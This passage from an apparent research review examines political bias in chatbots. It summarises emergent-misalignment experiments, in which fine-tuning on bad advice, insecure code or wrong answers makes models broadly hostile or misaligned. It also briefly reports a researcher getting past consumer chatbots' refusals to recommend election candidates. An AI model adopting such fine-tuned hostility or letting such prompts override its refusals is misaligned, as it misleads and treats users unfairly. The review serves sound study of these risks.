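Costa and Vicente say collapse can happen alongside a shift to a darker character, so both explanations could be true. In politics, collapse would turn a moderate partisan into a cruder and more extreme one. The model would look hostile, but it would have no lasting hostility toward one party.

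Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning switches a model wholesale to an evil persona. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation between distance and evilness of −0.73. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as medical advice in the form of code, cut the share of misaligned answers by about half on average. When the researchers instead told a model to be evil, distance made no difference.

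These results rule out a hostile character that appears equally in every task. They are compatible with a weaker persona account, in which the model infers that the author is a bad person mainly for certain kinds of request. On either view, hostility learned from political questions should spread more to requests for opinions than to requests for a translation or a table of turnout figures.

Another possibility is that the harm comes from training a model to state things it represents as false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on harmless but incorrect answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. After training on mathematics, 4 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the training answers were mildly wrong, and more than 60 per cent when they were the most wrong. When asked to choose between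 answers after training, the model still gave the true ones higher probability.

The persona account can explain this too, since someone who gives absurdly wrong answers is probably careless or dishonest. But the result raises a concern about political abuse, much of which consists of exaggerated factual claims, such as that everyone in the other party is a criminal. Training a chatbot to assert such claims might do damage even if the wording is civil.

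### Other people's voices and the assistant's own

Hostile text in pretraining data usually comes with clues about who wrote it, such as the name of a forum or the quarrel that came before. The same data includes news reports, recipes and polite letters by other people, so a model can predict the text more accurately by learning which clues go with hostility.

In most of the fine-tuning experiments, every bad answer is presented as the assistant's own. Nothing in the data suggests another author, so the easiest way to reduce the training loss is to change how the assistant behaves. Hostile pretraining text is usually not presented as the assistant's own, and this difference largely determines how far findings about emergent misalignment apply to it.

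The explanations lead to different expectations. Their proponents studied fine-tuning, so the entries for pretraining below are inferences.

| Explanation | Hostile text by many authors in pretraining | Hostile text in the assistant's voice in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Shift to a darker persona | The model gains hostile characters, but the assistant need not become one | The assistant becomes more like a hostile author, including on other subjects |
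| Persona-model collapse | Little effect, because varied authors give practice in keeping characters apart | All characters become cruder and less consistent |
| Closeness to the training text | Hostility appears mainly in contexts that resemble a quarrel | Hostility spreads to similar requests and fades on distant ones |
| Conflict with the model's beliefs | Little conflict, because the model is still learning what people claim and what is true | More misalignment when the model represents the hostile claims as false |

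Under all four, hostile text is more dangerous in the assistant's voice than in other people's.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this contrast without fine-tuning. The researchers put eight pieces of risky financial or sporting advice into the prompt of a Gemini model and then asked it 64 other questions. Broad misalignment stayed below 1 per cent when the advice appeared as documents to consult. When the same advice appeared as the assistant's earlier answers, broad misalignment was 30.0 points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sport.

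The speaker's identity mattered, but whether the prompt presented the text as behaviour to continue mattered most. When Liu and colleagues showed the financial advice as a log of the assistant's answers but did not ask the model to continue in the same way, only 3.9 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When they told it to continue the style of the documents, the rate rose from 0 to 68.0 per cent. Several other models showed no gap between the two presentations, and a prompt affects a model differently from training, so these results are only indirect evidence about pretraining.

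Political text can change a model's internal activity without changing what the assistant writes. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers pushed a base model and its post-trained version along the same political directions. An internal measure of partisanship moved by the same amount in both, but on political prompts the base model wrote partisan text while the post-trained version stayed balanced.

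But text in other voices can still affect how the assistant behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining text about AI systems affects a model's behavior before any harmful fine-tuning. That text was not in the assistant's voice, but it described AI systems like the assistant, which a rant about Democrats or Republicans does not. All four versions of the model became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice, so better behavior beforehand gave no special protection.

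Training on the assistant's text can also change what a model predicts the user will say. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used a coin-toss test like the one by Marks and colleagues, in which a model predicts a user's report of a toss that decides the model's next task. Llama 3.1 8B normally favoured the result that led to the harmless task. After fine-tuning on dangerous sports advice or risky financial advice, it favoured the result that led to the harmful task. Two larger Qwen models kept their original preference, but more weakly. Predicting a coin toss has little to do with giving sports or financial advice, so this is some evidence of a disposition that transfers between tasks.

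Fine-tuning on ordinary forum posts has had less consistent effects. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) compared a Qwen chatbot fine-tuned on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, with copies fine-tuned on a similar amount of Reddit text. The original chatbot scored 93.1 out of 100 for alignment, and the Reddit copies scored 92.5, 75.0 and 86.9 as the training became more intensive. All three Reddit copies became much less accurate on a test of common misconceptions. The Reddit posts were not selected for hostility, but the uneven scores suggest that training on ordinary human argument does not reliably make a model hostile in general.

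### Has anyone tried political hostility?

Most experiments on emergent misalignment have trained models on insecure code, bad advice or wrong answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compiles 49 fine-tuning datasets from this and related research. Two consist of political opinions, and none is described as hatred of a party or its supporters. No published experiment seems to have trained an assistant on hatred of a political group and then tested it on unrelated tasks. Any claim that training on political hostility would have effects similar to training on bad advice is therefore an inference.

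*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) is the closest political test. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 answers about economics, written in dry academic prose from either a right-leaning or a left-leaning viewpoint. The answers were factually defensible and did not mention parties or politicians. The right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Putting five of the training examples in a prompt moved the model in the same direction without fine-tuning, but by less.

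Some results were extreme. One version trained on right-leaning economics attributed most of the gap between Black and white people's IQ scores to genetics. The left-leaning version, when asked for the best case for violent revolution, argued that redistributing power typically requires violence or a credible threat of it. So a slant in the training text can lead to hostility, or at least to ideas that hostile people use, even when the text contains no abuse.

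The average scores are harder to interpret. Graham and colleagues used 85 leading questions to draw out hard-right views and 85 to draw out hard-left ones. GPT-4.1 then rated how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.09 on the hard-right questions and 0.11 on the hard-left ones. The right-leaning economics model scored 0.28 and 0.31, and the left-leaning one scored 0.17 and 0.37.

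That model became at least as extreme on the questions designed for the hard left, which should not have happened if the fine-tuning had simply created a right-wing author. Some of the change may be that the model became more willing to go along with leading questions. A model trained on pseudoscientific advice about food safety scored even higher, at 0.63 and 0.60, although its training had nothing to do with politics.

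Other studies measure hostility to groups, but start from non-political training. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that produced harmful stereotypes, discriminatory content and incitement to violence after fine-tuning on wrong trivia or insecure code. Domingues and colleagues measured such changes more systematically in eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on 13 of their datasets. They scored the change in each behaviour as

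(after − before) / (1 − before)

where the two rates are the shares of answers that show the behaviour. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means that every answer shows it. If 10 per cent of a model's answers were abusive before fine-tuning, for example, a score of 0.31 would mean about 38 per cent afterwards.

| Model | Abusive or toxic content | Discrimination |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.644 | 0.698 |
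| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.311 | 0.333 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.000 | −0.001 |

The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8, changed least, so results from older models may overstate the risk today. Qwen may instead have changed less because the fine-tuning method reached less of its unusual architecture.

The abuse score is weak evidence of uninvited hostility because many of its test prompts ask for insults or invite the model to agree with a toxic statement. The discrimination score, which is more relevant, uses questions that describe a situation without enough information to say who did something. The model errs if it guesses based on a stereotype. Training on insecure code alone raised this score by 0.18 on average, even though the same models gave no misaligned answers to the eight original questions. The stereotypes concern groups such as races and religions,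 not political parties.

A model can also start treating groups badly without learning from a bad author. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own context. Before fine-tuning, the models gave misaligned answers about gender equality 0.6 to 3.4 per cent of the time. Afterwards, they did so 29.2 to 51.1 per cent of the time, because they applied a behaviour outside the context where it was appropriate.

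The closest experiment to training an assistant on online abuse comes from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). Researchers trained a small Qwen base model to write replies like the most toxic and persuasive ones on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They added an explicit request for a mean or harassing reply to the training prompts. Four of the five wordings they tried led to lower harassment scores after training than a comparison method. This resembles the security-course control, since the request gives the abuse an explanation other than the assistant's character. But the researchers measured harassment, not whether the model became unfair in unrelated work.

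Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models on real political hostility in partisan tweets, but did not test them on unrelated tasks. A direct test would be to fine-tune one copy of a current chatbot on hostile answers about a party's voters, and another on the same words presented as quotations from identified people. Both would then summarise speeches, rank job applicants and answer questions unrelated to politics. If only the first copy became unfair, hostile examples in post-training would matter far more than the much larger amount of abuse in pretraining.

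## Do current chatbots treat political groups unequally when nobody asks them to?

Ordinary chatbots treat political groups unequally in several kinds of test, even without the training on bad examples that made models behave badly in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Some models support a proposal less often when it comes from a right-wing party, and some translate certain parties' speeches worse than others'. There is much less evidence that chatbots insult a party's supporters unprompted, or that they make worse decisions about people because of their party.

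### The same motion from a different party

Chen and Elderson Nosti had language models vote on 2,701 real parliamentary motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They gave the models only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often contains persuasive language. The models had to answer "for" or "against", except that they could also abstain on Spanish motions.

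The researchers first compared the models' votes with those of the parties. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones, such as Vox in Spain and the Progress Party in Norway. But agreement rates can mislead, because a model that supported almost every motion would agree most with parties that do the same, whatever their politics.

The researchers also placed the models on the same political map as the parties. They used a regression to predict experts' ratings of each party's ideology from its voting record, then applied it to the models' votes. On the Dutch map, the models were level with progressive and centre-left parties on economics, but closer to moderate parties such as the Christian Democrats on cultural questions.

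To isolate the effect of a party's name, the researchers ran the motions again and attributed each one in turn to every party in that country's parliament. They measured the change with an "Entity Bias Index":

EBI = (1/n) · Σ (R_party − R_none) × 100%

R_party is 1 if the model supports a motion attributed to the party and 0 if it opposes it. R_none is the same score when no party is named, and n is the number of motions. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions with no party named, and 540 of the same 1,000 when they are attributed to a party, the index for that party is −6 per cent.

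Most of the models became less supportive of a motion when it carried the name of a conservative or far-right party. This happened with mainstream parties, such as the Dutch VVD and the Spanish People's Party, as well as with more radical ones. The effect was especially strong in GPT-4o mini in all three countries. When a party's name increased support, the change was generally smaller and less closely tied to the party's ideology. There were exceptions, such as Mistral 7B, whose support fell for motions carrying the name of nearly any Norwegian party.

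The wording of each motion stayed the same and the researchers had removed random variation from the answers, so the party's name must have caused the change, but it is less clear why. The same sentence about asylum housing may imply different plans coming from a nationalist party than from a green one, and a careful human legislator might vote differently too. A model could also be imitating parliaments in which other parties routinely vote against the far right. The result would be better evidence of prejudice if the index stayed negative on motions about road repairs.

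The study is also a weak guide to today's chatbots because it tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and small open models, most of which had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Taking sides when pressed

Newer models have also favoured one side in tests by journalists and independent researchers. In June 2026 the Washington Post put more than two dozen political questions to six models and limited each answer to 30 words. Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that 80 per cent of the answers from OpenAI's model contained only left-leaning arguments. Google's model gave both sides in more than 90 per cent of its answers. Grok, from Elon Musk's company, gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, though more of its answers leaned left than right.

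The word limit probably exaggerated the slant, since 30 words leave little room for a second argument. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results. Google's model still fit in both sides, even on whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest, but few people would consider their one-sided answers to that question unfair.

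Before the 2026 midterm elections, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races. It told them to name one candidate and not to hedge, but did not ask for a candidate from a particular party. GPT chose the Democrat in 97 per cent of its answers and Grok chose the Republican in 92 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

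These percentages leave out refusals and candidates from outside the two main parties. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) gives the full counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. Each model responded 1,437 times. GPT recommended a Democrat 1,082 times and refused 313 times, while Grok recommended a Republican 952 times and refused 375 times. As shares of all responses, the percentages fall to 75 per cent for GPT and 66 per cent for Grok.

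Grok's choices may have depended heavily on what it found online. Bot Mutiny reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 per cent of Grok's answers, and posts or pages from X in 41 per cent. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, whereas GPT did so in 43. Listing the candidates may also have affected the refusals, but Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) also reports 27 refusals in 30 cases when Grok had no web access. If search was the main cause of Grok's choices, they are weak evidence about its pretraining.

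OpenAI replied that Convovo had used the developer interface with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT itself declines to tell people how to vote. The Princeton study of people's own accounts supports this, since ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate outright. But according to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, Parikh later used simple prompts to get round the refusals in the consumer apps, and the recommendations largely matched the earlier ones. The apps' refusals may therefore hide a bias that would otherwise affect their answers.

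Both tests measure slant, not hostility. The Post scored answers by which side's arguments they contained and ignored their tone. Convovo's figures show a consistent preference but not how strong it is, because a slight preference can produce the same forced choices as a strong one.

A consistent preference can still put a party at a disadvantage. Danish researchers built imaginary voters from real candidates' answers to an election questionnaire and asked chatbots to recommend a party to each one. Some models never put the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). Some of the imaginary voters presumably had the views of candidates from these parties, so the models were recommending other parties to those parties' natural supporters.

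*Beyond Western Politics* (2025) comes closer to measuring hostility. It reports that six models made extreme and potentially defamatory associations with political parties or figures, and that neutral prompts produced more bias than adversarial ones. These findings would be important evidence of harm without intent if the study's measure separated defamatory answers from slightly lopsided ones. It does not, because it counts nearly every answer as biased, with reported rates above 91 per cent for every model.

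### Worse translations for some parties

A chatbot can serve some politicians worse than others without expressing any opinion. In a 2025 study, Lerner and Yvon had chatbots translate speeches from the European Parliament and compared translation quality by the speaker's political affiliation. The chatbots translated speeches from the traditional left and right better than those from the radical left and the far right. They also translated Green speeches badly, so quality did not decline steadily towards the extremes.

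Their later paper, which linked worse translations to higher perplexity, used speeches available in 21 languages, giving 420 combinations of source and target language. The researchers scored the translations with two automatic measures, one that counts the words and phrases shared with a human translation and one that uses a trained model to estimate quality. They ranked the political groups for each combination, then averaged the rankings.

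The link held even when the researchers measured perplexity in a base model and translation quality in the chatbot built from it. A disadvantage that begins in pretraining can therefore persist when people use the chatbot to translate.

Contempt for the party is an unlikely explanation, because the prompt gave the model only the speech, not the speaker's party. Some speeches, such as improvised attacks full of idioms, are also harder for anyone to translate. The correlation has only one data point per political group, so a single unusual group could change it a lot.

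Researchers could attach different party names to the same speech, as Chen and Elderson Nosti did with motions, to test whether some parties' speeches are translated worse because of the party or because they are harder to translate. If the translations did not change with the party name, the cause would be the language of the speeches. Either way, people who follow a debate in translation would get a poorer version of some parties' arguments.

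### Deciding which attacks to remove

Social media platforms increasingly use language models to identify hate speech. A model that was stricter about attacks on one party than on the other would leave the second party's supporters less protected, even if it never wrote anything hostile. Feng and colleagues showed that training on partisan text can make a detector treat groups unequally. Two later studies tested whether a prompt alone can have the same effect.

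The first, Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025), in *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, found almost no effect. The researchers had a small model that can read images answer the Political Compass test as each of 200,000 invented people. They picked 60 personas with extreme results, 15 from each quarter of the compass, and had the model judge memes as each of them. They then measured how well the personas agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

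κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of memes on which two personas agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance agreement is 50 per cent and the personas agree on 93 per cent, kappa is 0.43/0.50, or 0.86. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

On the main set of memes, the average kappa was 0.863 for personas from the same quarter and 0.851 for personas from different quarters. Explicitly labelling personas as left-wing or right-wing made little difference on these memes. The gap was somewhat larger on a second, more varied set, where kappa was 0.849 and 0.859 within the two sides and 0.807 between them.

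Eight months later, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle et al., 2025) reported a much clearer effect. The researchers tested six models with 400 extreme personas each. As before, personas hardly changed overall accuracy. But the researchers also gave three of the models 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups and that human annotators had labelled hateful. The table gives the percentage of these posts that each model flagged.

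| Model | Attacks on Democrats, left persona | Attacks on Democrats, right persona | Attacks on Republicans, left persona | Attacks on Republicans, right persona |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 41.5 | 51.2 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 49.8 | 44.4 | 45.1 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.9 | 49.0 | 55.5 | 68.0 |

The smallest model was more likely to flag attacks on either party when given a left-wing persona than a right-wing one. The two larger models were more likely to flag attacks on a party when the persona shared its politics. For Llama 3.1 70B, the odds of flagging an attack on Democrats were 1.9 times as high with a left-wing persona as with a right-wing one, while the odds for an attack on Republicans were 0.59 times as high. The same pattern appeared for attacks on liberals and conservatives.

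The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the first used a small model and memes, whereas the clear effect in the second came from posts about politics. On general hate speech, the second study also found only a small gap in Llama 3.1 8B, with a kappa of 0.836 within each quarter and 0.826 between quarters. On the political posts, the values were 0.654 and 0.562 for the same model, and 0.583 and 0.414 for Llama 3.1 70B. Political personas therefore seem to matter most when the target is political, and perhaps more in larger models.

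In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families with many prompt wordings. In hate-speech detection, political personas had only a modest effect compared with the size of the model and the group under attack. The researchers concluded that the personas' effects depend on the task and the dataset.

These experiments only partly fit the definition of harm without intent. Nobody told the models to be lenient about attacks on the other side, but the researchers deliberately assigned them extreme personas. A platform might use personas to bring in a range of views and end up with partisan moderation by accident, but it would be unlikely to use only extreme ones.

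The table also can't show which party a model protects by default, because it compares left-wing with right-wing personas. The posts attacking Democrats are also different from those attacking Republicans, so one set may be nastier. A fairer test would use no persona and swap the party names in otherwise identical posts. It would also need to include harmless posts. Every post in this set was hateful, so the results don't show whether a model would wrongly remove ordinary criticism of one side.

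### Facts that change with the user

Chatbots can also treat the people they talk to unequally. The audits of sycophancy showed that when users state their politics, models often shift their opinions towards the user's. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) studies a less obvious case, in which users ask factual questions without stating their identity in the question.

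The researchers used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. The people had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. The researchers placed each conversation before a new yes-or-no question, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. They measured the probabilities that two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, gave to "yes" and "no". Because everyone's question was the same, a consistent difference between groups had to come from the earlier conversation.

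On politically charged facts, both models gave more liberal answers after conversations with women than with men, and more liberal answers to Hispanic users than to white ones. They gave more conservative answers to Black users than to white ones, and to older users than to younger ones. The models also varied their medical, legal and salary advice. The average differences in recommended salaries were small, at most a little over 400 dollars.

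The experiment does not isolate the effect of how people talk, which the paper's title gives as the cause of these changes. Some conversations were about the user's values or a controversial subject, so the models could have responded to opinions that people stated outright. Some users may also have mentioned their age or gender. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the result for Black users may not apply to Black Americans.

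The researchers did not compare Democrats with Republicans, so their results are evidence that a person's identity can affect the facts a chatbot gives them, but not that it gives supporters of one party worse information. If a model tells an older user that climate change has not affected the weather because it infers that the user is conservative, the user is worse off even if they welcome the answer.

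A chatbot could also treat users unequally by refusing one group's requests more often. Kearney and colleagues could not detect this because they looked only at the balance between "yes" and "no" answers. Researchers could test for it by having a declared Democrat and a declared Republican make the same requests, such as for help with a campaign speech or a complaint to a school board, and counting how often the chatbot refused each user.

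### Associations that a direct question misses

Like a person with implicit bias, a chatbot may reject a stereotype when asked about it but still act on it, so researchers look for indirect signs. Kearney and colleagues cite earlier work in which models shown a criminal defendant's tweets recommended harsher sentences when the tweets were in African American Vernacular English. The study concerned dialect, so it isn't evidence about how models treat political parties, but researchers could use its method to test that, since people's vocabulary can also reveal their politics.

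In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) looked for hidden political stereotypes in eight models. They told each model in English to answer the Political Compass test as, for example, a "French speaking person", and called any change in its score an explicit stereotype. They then gave the model the same test in French and called any change in its score an implicit stereotype. Their scale runs from −1 to 1, where higher scores are further to the economic right or more authoritarian.

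The persona moved Gemini 2.0 Flash by less than 0.03 on either axis, while the French version of the test moved it 0.242 to the right and 0.220 towards the authoritarian end. For Czech, GPT-4.1 mini moved in the same direction in both conditions, by 0.258 on the economic axis with the persona and 0.492 with the Czech test. The implicit effect of the test's language was often larger than the effect of the persona, though not in every model.

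The term "implicit stereotype" overstates the evidence here. A question in French may lead a model to draw on French political writing, which differs from English political writing regardless of what the model associates with French speakers. Translation can also make a statement milder or harsher. Löhr and colleagues had multilingual annotators check some of the translated statements, which reduces the translation problem but doesn't address the differences in political writing between languages.

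In the explicit test, Gemini 2.0 Flash's economic score moved 0.61 to the right when it answered as a white person, whereas Llama 4's did not move for any ethnic persona. Shifts like Gemini's reflect stereotypes about which groups hold which politics, not attitudes towards a party. But if a model linked whiteness with conservatism and also treated conservatives worse, it could disadvantage white people who had never mentioned politics.

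A model can also leave a political group out. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) examines the political affiliations that GPT-4o mini gives to people it makes up. With an indirect prompt, the model made 499 of 500 men and all 500 women liberals. This isn't hostile to conservatives, but anyone who used the model to write characters for a training exercise, or to stand in for survey respondents, would get almost no conservatives.

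### Choosing between people

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit of whether models treat job applicants differently because of race. The audit used 24,024 pairs of invented applicants, one Black and one white, for about 6,000 real job postings. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a smaller audit that used 210 CVs and names that suggested a race, ethnicity or Indian caste. It found little or no bias in any of the four models tested.

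There seems to be no comparable audit of hiring, lending or grading that varies only an applicant's political party. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) includes instructions that tell a model screening CVs to disregard political orientation as well as race and gender, but these instructions don't measure whether the model would otherwise penalize applicants for their politics.

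Results for race are a poor guide to how chatbots treat political groups. Developers have had more reason to train models against racial discrimination, which is illegal in hiring in many countries and has been studied for longer. Chen and Elderson Nosti point out that political bias may be more socially acceptable than bias over race or gender, so fewer of the people who rate answers in post-training may object to it. Applicants also choose to mention campaign work, and a recruiter might dislike that whichever party it was for, whereas a name can suggest race without any choice by the applicant.

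A good audit would therefore need three versions of each CV: one that mentions volunteering for the Democrats, one that mentions volunteering for the Republicans and one that mentions similar work for a charity with no political ties. Comparing the first two would measure partisan bias, and comparing them with the third would show whether the model penalises any mention of politics. Roy and colleagues found that models comparing two candidates were sensitive to the candidates' order, so scoring each CV separately would be safer.

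The audit would also have to be large to detect a slight bias. Suppose a model shortlists 50 per cent of Republican volunteers and 52 per cent of equally qualified Democratic ones. By the usual formula for two independent groups, researchers would need about 9,800 applications from each party to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. Matched pairs could reduce the number. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take only about 385 applications from each party. A small audit that found nothing could rule out the kind of favouritism that human partisans showed in the scholarship experiment, but not a slight bias that would affect many people if thousands of employers used the same model.

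## Do biased answers change what readers think of political opponents?

Slanted answers can shift readers' opinions on political issues, but no published experiment seems to show that a chatbot's default output makes people dislike their political opponents more. The two effects need separate evidence, because someone can come to approve of strikes without thinking worse of the people who oppose them.

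### A history lesson from GPT-4o

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of latent bias, the unprompted slant in a model's output. The researchers had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of two historical events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. The other was a 1968 student campaign for courses on the histories and cultures of ethnic minorities, led by groups called the Third World Liberation Front.

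The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read one of four versions. One version came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher but gave it no political instructions. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it a set of political opinions drawn from survey data. All the summaries were factually accurate, so the slant came from framing, such as which details a summary emphasised.

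Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d | Chance that a reader is more liberal than a Wikipedia reader |
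|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – | 50% |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 | 54% |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 | 58% |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 | 46% |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If the answers in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the chance in the last column is

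Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the default version, d/√2 is about 0.10, which gives 54 per cent. So if one reader of the default summary and one reader of Wikipedia were picked at random, the first would be the more liberal of the two about 54 per cent of the time. That is a small effect, but it is about half as large as the effect of the version that the researchers had deliberately made liberal.

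### How firm is the result?

If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 480 people. The margin of error on a d of 0.14 would then be about 0.13, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice the estimate.

Shu and colleagues also analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, and found no significant effect of the default summaries in any group. A further analysis gave moderate support for there being no effect in each group. But the overall effect is roughly an average of the group effects, so if it is real, at least one group must have been affected. The groups were probably too small to reveal a shift of 0.1 points. The deliberately liberal summaries moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative ones had a significant effect only on conservatives.

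Using Wikipedia as the baseline causes another problem, because Wikipedia may not be neutral. If its account of the strike leaned slightly to the right, a balanced summary would have left its readers with opinions to the left of the Wikipedia group's. No group answered the questions without reading anything, so the experiment cannot show where opinions started.

Both events were also protests that the left tends to admire. GPT-4o gave a liberal framing to many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black people, but the researchers did not test those summaries on readers. They asked readers about strikes and curricula, but not about Republicans, Democrats or anyone who had opposed the protesters.

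### When a chatbot just talks

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found no similar effect in conversation. They asked 1,523 Americans about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Many participants discussed a proposal with a chatbot for three minutes before giving their view on it.

The researchers had already measured the positions of 43 models, so for each topic they could choose models that leaned clearly left or right. They told some models to argue for a side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Other participants talked to a chatbot that presented both sides, or had no conversation.

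Models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect on whether readers agreed with the model's side (odds ratio 0.98, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17). Telling a model to argue for its side increased its influence by 10.6 percentage points.

A rough conversion makes the study comparable with the history experiment. Statisticians often estimate an odds ratio from Cohen's d with the formula

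odds ratio ≈ e^(πd/√3)

which turns 0.14 into about 1.29. For left-leaning models that behaved naturally, the interval found by Aldahoul and colleagues allows a leftward odds ratio of up to about 1.22. It therefore excludes an effect as large as the best estimate from Shu and colleagues, though not a somewhat smaller one.

The null result may mean that readers resist a model's default slant, or that the models expressed hardly any slant. The second explanation seems more likely, because natural conversations ended on the model's side only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when the researchers had told the model to argue. The models had shown their leanings when they had to answer "support" or "oppose", and a short discussion doesn't force that choice.

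Aldahoul and colleagues also put 1,019 political questions from real ChatGPT conversations to five newer models, and had three AI judges rate the answers. On the 883 questions for which all three judges gave valid ratings, a majority of them rated between 64 and 80 per cent of each model's answers neutral. Liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model, but many ordinary answers may contain too little slant to change anyone's mind. (The judges agreed with each other only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.)

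### When a chatbot has to give its opinion

An earlier study seemed to show much more influence. For *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered voters a few months before the 2024 US presidential election, when Joe Biden was still the expected Democratic candidate. Of these, 695 exchanged five messages with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo about Biden and Donald Trump. The other 240 wrote down their own views instead.

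Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. The average for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4. The increase was 1.5 to 2.3 points larger than among people who only wrote, depending on the model. Trump supporters and undecided voters moved towards Biden, while Biden supporters did not.

The paper's best-known result is a larger change, a rise in Biden's lead among the participants from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This rise depends on only 36 people who changed their choice, 16 of whom moved from undecided to Biden.

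Potter and colleagues did not tell the models whom to support, so the preference for Biden was the models' own. But the system prompt told the models to include their "own subjective thoughts" on the two candidates' policies in every reply, and to hide this instruction. Consumer chatbots usually avoid giving such opinions, as ChatGPT did in the Princeton audit. The experiment therefore shows the effect a model's preference can have when an operator makes the model express it, which differs from someone asking ChatGPT about a tax bill.

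### Slant that researchers added

In other experiments, researchers chose the slant themselves. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues added hidden instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo that made it liberal or conservative, and compared these versions with a neutral one. The participants were 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats.

In one task, participants played a mayor who had to divide a budget among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. These are large changes after about five messages, although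 the decisions had no real consequences.

About 54 per cent of the people who talked to a biased version recognised that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no significant sign that they were less affected than the rest. The sample may have been too small to reveal a difference.

The neutral version of the model, which had no added slant, also moved members of both parties to the left on two little-known topics that liberals tend to support, multifamily housing and a 1900 wildlife law called the Lacey Act. The model's own bias could explain this, or people may tend to like a wildlife law once they learn what it does. The experiment had no group that read a different neutral source to compare.

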